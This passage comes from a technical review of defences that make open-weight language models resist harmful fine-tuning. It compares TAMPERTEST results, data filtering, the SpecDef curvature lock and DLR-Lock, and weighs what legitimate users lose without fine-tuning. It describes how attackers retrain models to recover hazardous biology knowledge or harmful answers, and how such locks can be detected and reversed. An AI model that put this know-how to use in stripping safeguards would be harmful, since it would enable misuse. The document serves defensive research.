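### Measuring resistance throughout the attack

A score taken only at the end of an attack treats a defence that fails at step 50 like one that fails at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, instead tested models every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. At each check, they multiplied safety, the share of WMDP biology questions answered wrongly, by capability, the average score on MMLU and two other general tests:

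R(t) = safety(t) × capability(t).

The tamper resistance integral is the area under R(t) over the whole attack, where R(t) is the share of hazardous questions the model answers wrongly multiplied by its score on general tests. Because the two are multiplied, a model that does badly on general tests gets a low value even if it answers every hazardous question wrongly. The published values are all below 1, so they must be averages over the steps rather than totals. A model that answered half the hazardous questions wrongly and scored 60% on general tests throughout the attack would have a value of 0.30.

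Surprisingly, the best of the eleven models was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, which scored 0.358. A Llama 3 model protected by latent adversarial training scored 0.321, an undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size 0.316, and a circuit-broken Llama 3 model 0.297. TAR came last with 0.145, although the paper's text gives 0.161.

Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that latent adversarial training gives the best balance among the defences, but they tested each model on only 100 questions per benchmark. Halving the number of examples per training step changed the undefended Llama model's result by 0.022, more than four times the gap between its result and that of the model with latent adversarial training. That gap is too small to show that the defence helped.

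The measure also gives high scores to models that never knew much about the hazard. As Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest, Phi-3-Mini's high score might reflect its training data, much of it synthetic, rather than any ability to resist further training. Reporting how far each model's safety fell from its starting level would be more informative for comparing defences.

TAR scored lower than a model that guessed every answer would. Such a model would get about 75% of the hazardous questions wrong and 25% of the general ones right, for a score of about 0.19. TAR averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability, so it answered both kinds of question correctly less often than a guesser would. It probably often failed to give a valid answer, which the test counts as safe. Most of its apparent safety could therefore have come from the model no longer working properly.

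### Filtering compared with unlearning

None of these comparisons includes a model from *Deep Ignorance*. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model alongside a Llama 3 chat model and nine other defences applied to the Llama model. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested it on another 255. Training stopped when the model scored above 60% or after 510 steps, which is three passes through the training questions.

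The next table shows how many steps each model took to pass 60%, averaged over three runs. Its columns cover three of the five learning rates: the lowest, ten times the lowest, and the highest, which was thirty times the lowest. Where a model didn't pass 60%, it gives the model's final score.

| Model | Score at start | Lowest rate | Ten times higher | Thirty times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
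| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1 | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9 | Not passed (55.8) | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Not passed (46.8) | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Not passed (30.7) | 66 | 66 |
| Strong filter | 40.8 | Not tested | Not passed (47.6) | 126 |

At the lowest rate, TAR looks nearly unbreakable, and RMU and RepNoise also last the full 510 steps. At ten times that rate, every unlearned model in the table passes 60% within about 66 steps. Rosati and colleagues conclude that all the earlier methods fail once a tester varies the learning rate. (Their own method, SpecDef, makes the model fail to train on anything, which the next section covers.)

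The filtered model lasted longest, needing about twice as many steps as TAR at the highest rate. It had also lost far less general capability than TAR. This is the best combination of resistance and usefulness in any of these comparisons. But 126 steps is not many, and it seems at first to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that the filtered models were still behind after 10,000 steps.

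### Why 126 steps and 10,000 steps can both be right

The training data differed most. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of scientific papers, which contain the relevant facts but are not written as test questions. Rosati and colleagues used questions from the test itself. Their 126 steps, with six questions each, covered 756 questions, less than one pass through the set. This was far less text, but it was much closer to what the test measured.

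Shortcuts in WMDP's questions probably affected the results too. A model that learned the question writers' habits could improve on unseen questions without learning much biology. O'Brien and colleagues had guarded against this by removing some questions and adding a test without answer options, but Rosati and colleagues drew the test in their comparison from the ordinary WMDP questions.

The undefended Llama model's results give some support to this explanation. Its score rose from 48.2% to over 60% after training on only 120 questions at the middle rate in the table. So few questions can't have taught it much virology, so the training must have drawn out knowledge it already had, taught it how to take the test, or both. The filtered model should have had less knowledge to draw out, so learning to take the test may explain more of its gain.

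General practice with multiple-choice questions can't fully explain the gain, because it had raised the score of O'Brien and colleagues' weakly filtered model by only about two points. That score came from a version of the test without the shortcut questions, so shortcuts specific to WMDP could still have contributed. Some of the gain may also be real knowledge, since the practice questions contained correct answers on closely related subjects.

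The learning rate explains why the filtered model seemed so resistant in one column and not in the next. Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered version learns effectively only from the middle rate upwards, so they tested the filtered model at just the middle and highest rates. Its resistance for 510 steps at the middle rate may be due more to the model itself than to the filter.

The two studies also judged the filtered model by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it kept scoring below an otherwise identical unfiltered model, while Rosati and colleagues measured when it passed a fixed score. Rosati and colleagues' table has no unfiltered version of the same model, only Llama, which had much more pretraining. An unfiltered version might also have needed more than Llama's 10 steps at the highest rate, in which case filtering would not explain all of the filtered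 model's lead over TAR.

A fairer comparison would be to fine-tune the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart on the same WMDP questions, at several learning rates, and score both on the version of the test without answer options. If the filtered model caught up on that version within a few hundred steps, filtering would offer much less protection than the 10,000-step result suggests. If it stayed behind, most of the jump to 60% probably came from better test-taking.

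## A model that cannot be fine-tuned at all

Rosati and colleagues introduced SpecDef, short for Spectral Deformation, in February 2026, in the same paper as their comparison of earlier defences. It rewrites some of a finished model's weights so that the model gives almost exactly the same answers as before but breaks down when anyone fine-tunes it, whether the training is harmful or harmless.

### Curvature and the largest stable step

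The more sharply the loss curves, the smaller a training step must be to avoid overshooting the bottom. A step that is too long ends higher on the opposite side than it started, where the slope is steeper, so the next step is even longer.

For a single weight w with loss ½Lw², where L is the curvature, each gradient descent step at learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηL. At η = 1/L, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/L and 2/L, it overshoots the minimum on each step but still gets closer, and above 2/L it moves further away each time and diverges. Training normally uses one learning rate for the whole model, so the most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate for every weight.

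Rosati and colleagues considered three ways to slow down an attacker. One is to trap the training in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find. Another is to move the weights far from any good solution, but a pretrained model already starts close to good solutions for many tasks. They therefore chose the third, increasing the curvature.

### An example with two weights

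Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, its output is b·a·x, and its loss is ½(b·a·x − y)². Let x = 1, y = 2 and a = b = 1, so the output is 1 and should be 2. The curvature in b is a²x² = 1, so the learning rate for b must stay below 2.

Multiplying a by 1,000 and dividing b by 1,000 leaves the output unchanged for every x, so people who only run the model would notice nothing. But the curvature in b is now 1,000², or a million, so the learning rate for b must stay below 0.000002. The table shows the result of training b for one step at a learning rate of 0.1.

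| Version | a | b | Output | Curvature in b | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Rescaled | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,001 |

A learning rate of 0.000001 is ideal for b. The gradient has grown a thousandfold, so one step takes b to 0.002 and the output to 2. But this rate is too low for the rest of the model. If another weight still has a curvature of 1, its error halves in about seven steps at a learning rate of 0.1 but takes about 693,000 steps at 0.000001. The weight a would learn even more slowly, because its curvature has fallen to a millionth. Anyone training the model therefore has to choose between a rate that makes b diverge and one that leaves nearly all the other weights where they were.

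These figures are for plain gradient descent, but most of Rosati and colleagues' experiments used AdamW, a common optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large its gradient. With AdamW, an update to b changes the output a thousand times as much as before, rather than a million times.

### Applying the idea to a large model

A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values measure the stretch. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a chosen multiplier and adds a layer next to each matrix that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. The two changes cancel in exact arithmetic. Rosati and colleagues changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

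The loss's sharpest curvature has a proven lower bound that rises in proportion to a weight matrix's largest singular value, provided the neighbouring layers don't cancel the effect. A developer can therefore raise the curvature as far as necessary by multiplying that singular value, without training the model. Higher curvature lowers the largest learning rate at which fine-tuning is stable. Many language models learn nothing useful at rates below about 0.000001, so the aim is to push the largest stable rate below that. This suggests multiplying the singular value by about a million, though smaller multipliers were enough in several tests.

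The step from high curvature to slow training has weaker support. For the fastest standard method that uses only gradients, on a convex loss, the paper gives the number of steps as

√(2LD²/ε) − 1,

where D is the distance to the solution and ε is the excess loss the attacker will accept. If L rises a millionfold, this number rises about a thousandfold. But the formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, which isn't the same as a number that is always needed. The condition-number theory had the same gap, so the case for SpecDef rests mostly on experiments.

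### How the locked models responded to training

Locking a model is quick. Rosati and colleagues needed under 15 seconds to treat ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights. TAR, by comparison, required 750 rounds of simulated attacks on a smaller model.

The locked models also kept their general capability. With multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and a billion, scores on WMDP, MMLU and three tests of reasoning and common sense moved by at most one point. Perplexity on encyclopaedia text changed by at most 0.02. The perplexity check is useful because TAR caused only a moderate loss on MMLU even though the model's writing was garbled, and a model that writes garbled text would probably predict ordinary text badly too.

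Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned language models three times at each of several learning rates. They stopped a run when the model passed 60% on the measure of hazard or when it diverged, which they defined as its perplexity doubling. The last three columns of the table show the number of learning rates at which all three runs diverged.

| Test | Steps to pass 60% without the lock | Learning rates tested | Multiplier 1,000 | Multiplier 10,000 | Multiplier 1,000,000 |
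|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning biology | 26–120 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | 40–293 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, harmful answers | 193–580 | 3 | 1 | 3 | – |

In the biology test, the model had first gone through ELM, the unlearning method that fine-tuning had easily reversed. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged, most by the first check at step 10. Protecting Llama's refusals took a much larger multiplier. The GPT-OSS attacks used low-rank adapters, which had defeated TAR.

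A lock with too small a multiplier can make a model easier to misuse than no lock would. At the lowest learning rate, the unlocked Llama model took 293 steps to pass the harmfulness threshold. With a multiplier of 1,000, runs ended after an average of 33 steps, either because the model collapsed or because it passed the threshold. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 580 and 16 steps. Rosati and colleagues explain that the larger gradients speed up training until the steps become too large to be stable.

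They also tried three optimisers that account for curvature. The most successful one still trained the model at a multiplier of 1,000 but diverged in every run at 100,000.

SpecDef's theory predicts that a model trained at too high a learning rate will keep diverging, but a test that stops when perplexity doubles can't confirm this. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that a model could resist at the start of an attack and stop resisting a few steps later.

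The same researchers locked Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator with 860 million weights, after an earlier method had removed its ability to produce nudity. They then trained adapters on nude images. A detector found nudity in 119 generated images on average without a defence and in 62 with IMMA, an earlier defence for image models. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000 on all 48 targeted matrices, the detector found none. Locking only one matrix reduced the count only to 103. Locking took 20 seconds, compared with 343 for IMMA.

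A nudity detector also finds no nudity in a ruined image. In a companion test, Rosati and colleagues tried to retrain the generator to produce images in Van Gogh's style. With the same strong setting, every image came out black. They count this as a success because an attacker wants a working model.

### Harmless training fails too

In the two-weight example, the curvature in b is a²x², which doesn't depend on the desired output y or on what the data is about. SpecDef uses no harmful examples, so the defender doesn't have to guess which dataset an attacker will choose. For the same reason, the method can't make an exception for a hospital's records. Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation that it "prevents training on all distributions".

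The researchers did not set out to measure how the lock affects harmless fine-tuning of a large model. They treat all four of their main scenarios as attacks: relearning hazardous biology, learning to give harmful answers, restoring nudity and restoring a painter's style. But the lock also stopped a model from imitating Van Gogh, which is not hazardous in the way that weapons or cyber offence are. In a small demonstration of the theory, they also trained tiny networks to predict random numbers from other random numbers. Networks with higher singular values needed more training steps, though the data contained nothing harmful.

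SpecDef therefore has almost the opposite drawbacks to TAR or a broad data filter. A locked model keeps its general capability and neighbouring knowledge, including ordinary virology, but can no longer be fine-tuned.

Blocking fine-tuning also does nothing to make the released model's answers safer. To restrict the model, the developer has to remove knowledge or train refusals before blocking fine-tuning, and accept any resulting loss of usefulness.

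Rosati and colleagues suggest that later work could limit the effect to particular kinds of data by aligning those data with particular singular values, an idea they take from Zheng and colleagues. In July 2026, some of the Rosati group published a follow-up paper on distribution-specific curvature control. Such a method would still struggle where harmful and harmless data look alike, as they may in virology.

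### Compressed copies

Many people run open-weight models that have been compressed by quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. A model's eight billion weights then take up about 4 gigabytes instead of 16, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Rosati and colleagues tried to defeat the lock by quantizing the model. This immediately destroyed the model's numerical stability, so they left the results out of the paper. They present the attempt as a failed attack, but an ordinary user who quantized the model to fit it on a laptop would run into the same problem.

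Four bits can represent only 16 values. In a simplified case where a group of weights ranges from −10,000 to 10,000, those values are about 1,333 apart. Rounding to them erases details of size 1, which may hold most of what the model learned in an inflated layer. The added layer then shrinks the inflated directions but can't restore what the rounding removed.

More careful compression might avoid the damage, but the paper gives no measurements that would settle this. The developer could also publish a compressed copy without the lock, but people can fine-tune compressed models with adapters, so an attacker would start from that copy. On present evidence, using SpecDef is likely to prevent standard compression as well as fine-tuning.

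The added layers also make the model larger. When Rosati and colleagues locked every layer of a small language model, it grew from about 360 million weights to 876 million. Locking only a few layers of a large model adds proportionally less.

### Accidents, casual misuse and determined attackers

Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only for safety settings, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and not for security settings, where somebody is. Their main theoretical result is that an informed attacker can restore ordinary training, and that the work required grows linearly with model size. This result applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, and they conclude that no defence of this kind can guarantee security.

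Undoing the lock took modest extra memory and time in the researchers' own test. For the small model with every layer locked, undoing a multiplier of ten million raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. One consumer graphics card could handle that. Undoing the lock on a much larger model would require expensive hardware, but so does fine-tuning a model of that size without a lock.

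The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the extra work an attacker has to do. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) argue that an informed attacker can detect and reverse all known locks of this kind, which rewrite a model's weights without changing its output, with negligible extra work. Rosati and colleagues made no attempt to hide SpecDef's changes and acknowledge that it isn't secure, so the work needed to defeat the version they tested is probably closer to negligible than to the theorem's limit.

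The lock is more useful against accidents. A locked model can't lose its refusals through harmless fine-tuning, because the training fails visibly. But the lock works by blocking all fine-tuning, so a hospital that needs a fine-tuned version of the model can't make one.

The lock should also stop a casual misuser who follows a standard recipe and gives up when the model collapses. That protection may not last, because only one person has to defeat the lock. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that an attacker could recover an unlocked model and distribute it to others, who would then not have to defeat the lock themselves. An unlocked copy would also attract users who only wanted to train on harmless data.

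### Rewriting weights can change a test's result

If rewriting the weights can slow training without changing the model's answers, it can also speed training up. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) used this to question the evidence for data filtering. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on WMDP's biology questions, using a simpler optimiser than in the SpecDef tests.

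As released, the unfiltered model typically passed 60% on its training questions after 125 updates, and the filtered model after 150. When the unfiltered model was rewritten in a way that left its answers unchanged, it took 225 updates, which made it look more resistant than the filtered model. After a different rewriting, the filtered model matched the original unfiltered one on the training questions. The researchers conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once a tester allows for such changes.

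That conclusion goes further than their results. On questions left out of training, the faster version of the filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model scored 60%, so some gap may remain, though three runs are too few to be sure. The attack was also short, at 293 updates, and used test questions instead of the scientific papers in O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack. The experiment does show that a claim of resistance should hold for the fastest-learning version of the weights that an attacker could easily produce. Few earlier tests checked this.

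### Locks that charge more or need a key

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple designed a different lock, DLR-Lock, which makes fine-tuning take more computing resources instead of making it diverge. It replaces some of the model's blocks with deep stacks of thin layers, which have about as many weights as the original blocks and are trained to give the same outputs. Someone running the model can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but the usual training method has to keep them to calculate the gradients, so the memory needed for training grows with the depth of the stack.

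Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the compute needed for ordinary fine-tuning grows at least in proportion to the model's width divided by the width of the thin layers. For a model 4,096 numbers wide with thin layers of 64, that ratio is 64, though the actual increase also depends on a constant that the theory doesn't determine. They report that the locked models kept their original abilities and that none of the informed attacks they tried made adaptation easy again. No outside group is known to have tested the method.

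They acknowledge that people with harmless purposes also pay the higher cost. A well-funded hospital could still train the model, which would be impossible under SpecDef, but so could a well-funded attacker. As with the repair of filtered protein models, who can train the model depends on budget rather than purpose.

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes making fine-tuning depend on the developer's permission. Early in pretraining, the developer chooses a sparse subset of the weights, trains only those from then on, and releases the model without revealing which weights they are. Anyone who fine-tunes without this list has to update all the weights, which makes training unstable. The developer can still authorise chosen users, such as a hospital it has vetted, to fine-tune the model. However, legitimate users would each have to ask the developer, and if the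 list leaked, anyone could fine-tune the model.

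## What users would lose without fine-tuning

Making a model resistant to fine-tuning does not make its answers worse, so it only affects people who would have trained the model further. How much they lose depends on how much fine-tuning would have helped them and how well they could manage without it.

### What still works on a locked model

Users can adapt a model substantially without changing its weights. They can put instructions and examples in the prompt, or add retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and pastes them into the prompt. They can also connect the model to tools, such as a database or a program that runs code. A hospital could run a locked model on its own computers and have it search the hospital's guidelines and look up test results without fine-tuning.

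A hospital can keep its records private by running an open model on its own machines, even if the model can't be fine-tuned, though people often give private data as a reason for fine-tuning open models. Fine-tuning resistance would only stop the hospital from training the model on those records, for example to teach it doctors' abbreviations from more notes than fit in a prompt.

Dataconomy (2025) summarises McKinsey's advice, which is based on a survey and expert interviews. McKinsey recommends open models to companies that need full access to the weights, low costs or deep fine-tuning for a specialised field. It recommends closed models to companies that care more about a quick launch, managed security or coverage of many languages. A locked model would still offer access to the weights and some of the savings, but companies couldn't fine-tune it. The advice doesn't include figures on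 how many companies choose open models in order to fine-tune them.

### Uses that need the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models. In 258 of the papers, researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. The table shows these uses and how a lock such as SpecDef would probably affect each one. Some papers count in several rows.

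| Use | Share of the 258 papers (%) | With a lock |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67 | Fails |
| Examining the model's internals | 27 | Works, unless the study also trains the model |
| Compression | 27 | Standard methods probably fail |
| Other modifications | 16 | Depends on the change |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of text | 8 | Fails |
| Combining models | 8 | Fails if it involves training |
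| Testing hardware | 1 | Running the model works, training it fails |

Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the 67% is not the share of all open-model research that involves fine-tuning. It also can't be applied to businesses, which rarely publish what they do.

Of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model, 149 trained it on new data, usually to improve it in a particular field. Researchers at Ohio State University, for example, fine-tuned several open models on chemistry, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Both were leading closed models at the time.

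Other researchers trained GPT-2 further on Spanish and Llama 2 on Chinese. Speakers of languages with little text available for training probably need fine-tuning even more than Spanish or Chinese speakers do. A prompt can hold a glossary and some sample sentences, but not as much text as a model normally needs to learn to write a language well. Hugging Face (2026) reports that open weights also let governments fine-tune models on local data under their own laws.

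Fine-tuning can also repair faults. For example, it halved wrongful refusals by Wang and colleagues' SEAM model. Users of a locked model could try to correct such a fault in the prompt. If that failed, they would have to wait for the developer to publish a new version, which would not happen if the developer had stopped maintaining the model.

Safety researchers would also lose some experiments. They could still read a locked model's internal activations and continue much of the work on how models reach their answers. But some studies track how a model's weights change as it is trained, to find out which data influenced its behaviour. The tests of fine-tuning resistance described earlier also needed open models that researchers could train. If every new open model came with an effective lock, outside researchers could run these experiments only on older models.

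### What the number of derivative models shows

Hugging Face counts derivative models, which are uploaded models made from an existing one. In March 2026 it reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In a later report, quoted by Constellation Research, it counted 151,448 and said the number had grown by 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. Google's models had 82,506.

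These totals include much more than fine-tuning. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, counts fine-tuned, quantized and merged models and adapters as derivatives. People make quantized copies to compress a model, not to give it new abilities, so a lock that allowed quantization would not affect those copies.

Many derivatives also have few users. According to Hugging Face, about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of downloads. Many of the rest may be experiments or coursework. But a company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff has no reason to upload it, so these figures exclude some of the most valuable uses.

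Counting downloads gives more weight to the models people use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads and had annotators classify 2,875 of the most popular models. In that group, the share of downloads going to quantized models rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. The share going to models made with low-compute fine-tuning methods, such as adapters, rose from 6.5% to 8.8%. Longpre and colleagues call downloads at best a proxy for use. One download may serve one student or a company with a million customers.

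Most of the models people download are small. The median had about 406 million weights in 2025. Many were built to search or classify text, and Hugging Face notes that models of this size also handle tagging and document processing. A developer worried about biological weapons would have little reason to lock them against fine-tuning. If developers locked only their most capable models, people who fine-tune small ones for a single task would lose very little.

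### Fine-tuning and retrieval in medicine

Controlled comparisons better show how much fine-tuning improves a model. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with MedGemma 4B, a version trained further on medical material. Both models answered 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without passages retrieved from a collection of medical explanations. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

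| Model | Question only | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3 | 51.4 |

Medical training raised the score by 6.8 points. Retrieved passages raised the general model's score by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance, and the medical model did slightly worse with them than without them. The medical model correctly answered 231 questions that the general model missed, but it missed 144 that the general model got right.

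This is good evidence that training can add something a simple retrieval system doesn't. It is weaker evidence about what users would lose under a lock, because Google did the medical training. A developer could train a medical version, lock it and publish it alongside the general one, and hospitals would keep this gain. They would lose whatever they could have added by training the model on their own records, which Buskila did not test.

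The retrieval system may also have been poor. Buskila notes that his collection was broad but not authoritative, and that a four-billion-weight model may struggle to use three extra passages while solving a problem. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) shows how much a retrieval system's design can matter. On MedQA, the test that Buskila used, plain retrieval of 16 passages scored 66.0%. Filtering out unhelpful passages and rewriting the search query raised the score to 76.2%. That gain is larger than the one from medical training in Buskila's experiment, but the two can't be compared directly because the test conditions differed.

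A medically trained model isn't always better than a general one either. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026), a general Gemma 3 model scored 55.9% on MedQA, while LLaMA-Med42, a medical version of Llama, scored 55.5%. The comparison shows that switching to another general model can sometimes replace fine-tuning, though it doesn't isolate the effect of medical training because the models have different origins. Prompting LLaMA-Med42 to reason step by step raised its score to 59.7%, but the test took more than 30 times as long to run.

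### A coding product built on an open model

A company can achieve much larger gains by investing heavily in further training. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, started from the Chinese company Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company first continued the model's pretraining, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempted many programming tasks, and training made the more successful attempts more likely.

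The table compares the result, Composer 2, with the original model and two closed models of the time. Scores are percentages, and Cursor ran most of the tests itself.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

The largest gain, 25.3 points, was on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Composer 2 had also trained with the tools it used in the test, so some of the gain must come from familiarity with them. That familiarity helps Cursor's customers, who use the same tools, but the improvement may not carry over to other settings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, Moonshot's own score for Kimi K2.5 was 73.0%. Compared with that score, further training added less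 than a point.

There is some outside evidence that the approach works. Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. If Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 with an effective lock against fine-tuning, Cursor would have had to start from another open model or train its own.

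Other companies have done similar work, with less published evidence of the benefit. According to Forrester, Thomson Reuters and Harvey have trained open-weight models for legal work, and the insurer Travelers has done so for underwriting. Tech Mahindra has made a model for Hindi. Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* quotes the claim that a small model tuned on a company's own data "outperforms a hosted generalist at the organization's actual work". That is plausible for a narrow task, but the article gives no measurements. These launches show that companies think fine-tuning is worth paying for, but not how much it improved the models.

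### What closed models show about the need for fine-tuning

Most people who use AI can't change the model's weights. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Researchers who use closed models also manage with prompting. Miller and colleagues found no papers in their sample that fine-tuned GPT-4 or Claude 3, so they searched separately for examples of closed-model fine-tuning. They found eight, all using GPT-3 models.

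OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, access has also required having used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. The notice still appears in a version of the page that covers GPT-6, so new customers can't fine-tune that model or any other through the self-serve platform.

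OpenAI's existing fine-tuning customers have had few models to choose from. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer pointed out that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for ordinary fine-tuning, and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Both are older than OpenAI's flagship models. Anthropic and Google set their own terms, so OpenAI's decision to wind down fine-tuning doesn't determine what their customers can do.

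Only a year earlier, OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as "the tailored option". Sawers (2026) argues that the most capable models have reduced the need for it because they already follow instructions well enough. The coding results fit this argument, since GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on CursorBench than a model trained specifically for Cursor. But some demand remains. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that hundreds of customers have run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of these two OpenAI models. Microsoft is letting those customers continue to fine-tune the models.

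The success of closed models shows that a model can be very useful to people who can't fine-tune it. It is much weaker evidence that users of open models would lose little if they couldn't fine-tune them. People who need to change a model's weights have probably already chosen an open one, so the users of closed models are disproportionately people who don't need to. Closed models have also tended to be more capable before any fine-tuning. For example, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored about 28 points below the closed model GPT-5.4 on CursorBench, so its users had more to gain from training it.

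The provider of a closed model also keeps training it and can replace it after finding a fault. Someone who downloads a locked model doesn't get the provider's later improvements and can't make their own.

### Fine-tuning run by the provider

Provider-run fine-tuning is a compromise between a locked model and one that anyone can train. The customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training. A developer of open models could offer this service while releasing only locked weights. It would keep an unlocked copy, fine-tune it for a hospital, for example, and give the hospital a locked version of the result. This would suit a hospital that has suitable records it is allowed to share and needs only standard training.

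Fine-tuning through a developer's hosted service would not suit a hospital whose records can't leave the building, or a government that wants to avoid depending on a foreign company.

Researchers would often find fine-tuning through a provider's service too restrictive. Miller and colleagues note that commercial services disclose little or nothing about how they train a model, which limits the scientific value of most work based on them. These services also don't let researchers try new training methods. For example, a team from the University of Virginia and Princeton University developed a simpler way to train models on human preferences and tested it on two open models, which they could not have done through a provider's service. The services don't accept datasets large enough for continued pretraining either.

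Customers also depend on the provider to keep the service running. OpenAI will let them use their fine-tuned models only until it retires the base model. It plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026, and recommends GPT-5.4 nano as the new base model. One customer in the forum thread asked whether this meant they had wasted their money. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model can keep using that model as long as it has a computer that can run it.

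### An estimate with invented numbers

Suppose that 20% of a model's deployments involve fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning raises the share of tasks completed successfully from 70% to 85%. The other 80% of deployments use the model as released and succeed at 70% of tasks. These numbers are invented. Without a lock, the average success rate is

0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 70% = 73%.

With a lock, every deployment succeeds at 70% of tasks. The lock therefore lowers the average success rate by 3 percentage points, but users who relied on fine-tuning lose 15 points, and their failure rate doubles from 15% to 30%. A defence that lowered every deployment's success rate by 3 points would reduce the average by the same amount but spread the loss evenly.

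This assumes that people who can't fine-tune have no better option than the model as released. They might instead write better prompts, improve their retrieval system or switch to another model. If f is the share of deployments that would have used fine-tuning, F the success rate with it and S the success rate with the best substitute, the average loss is f(F − S). The table keeps f at 20% and F at 85%.

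| Success rate with the best substitute | Loss to those who would have fine-tuned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 points | 3 points |
| 75% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 80% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 85% | 0 points | 0 points |

The medical comparison would be near the top of this table, because Buskila's retrieval system recovered only about an eighth of the gain from medical training. A better system might have recovered more. Cursor's loss would depend on the substitute. If it had only the original Kimi model, it would lose 25.3 points on its own test. If it offered its customers GPT-5.4 instead, it would lose nothing on that test, but it would depend on OpenAI and, by its own figures, pay more to run each task.

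The average also depends heavily on f, which nobody has measured. The first row's average loss would be 0.75 points if 5% of deployments used fine-tuning and 7.5 points if half did. Derivative counts can't be used to estimate f, because they include quantized copies and leave out private models.

Success rates can understate the loss when a task has a minimum standard. If a hospital can use a model only when it gets at least 80% of cases right, a substitute that gets 75% right is worthless there, even though the table shows a loss of only 10 points. A substitute that reaches 80% would keep most of the value.

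People could also fine-tune an unlocked model instead. As long as unlocked models of similar quality exist, locking one more takes very little away from its legitimate users, but it also does little to stop an attacker, who can switch to the same alternatives. If every developer locked its new models effectively, the unlocked ones would gradually become outdated. Locks would then do more to stop attackers, but legitimate users would also lose more by not being able to fine-tune.

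## What developers and laws require today

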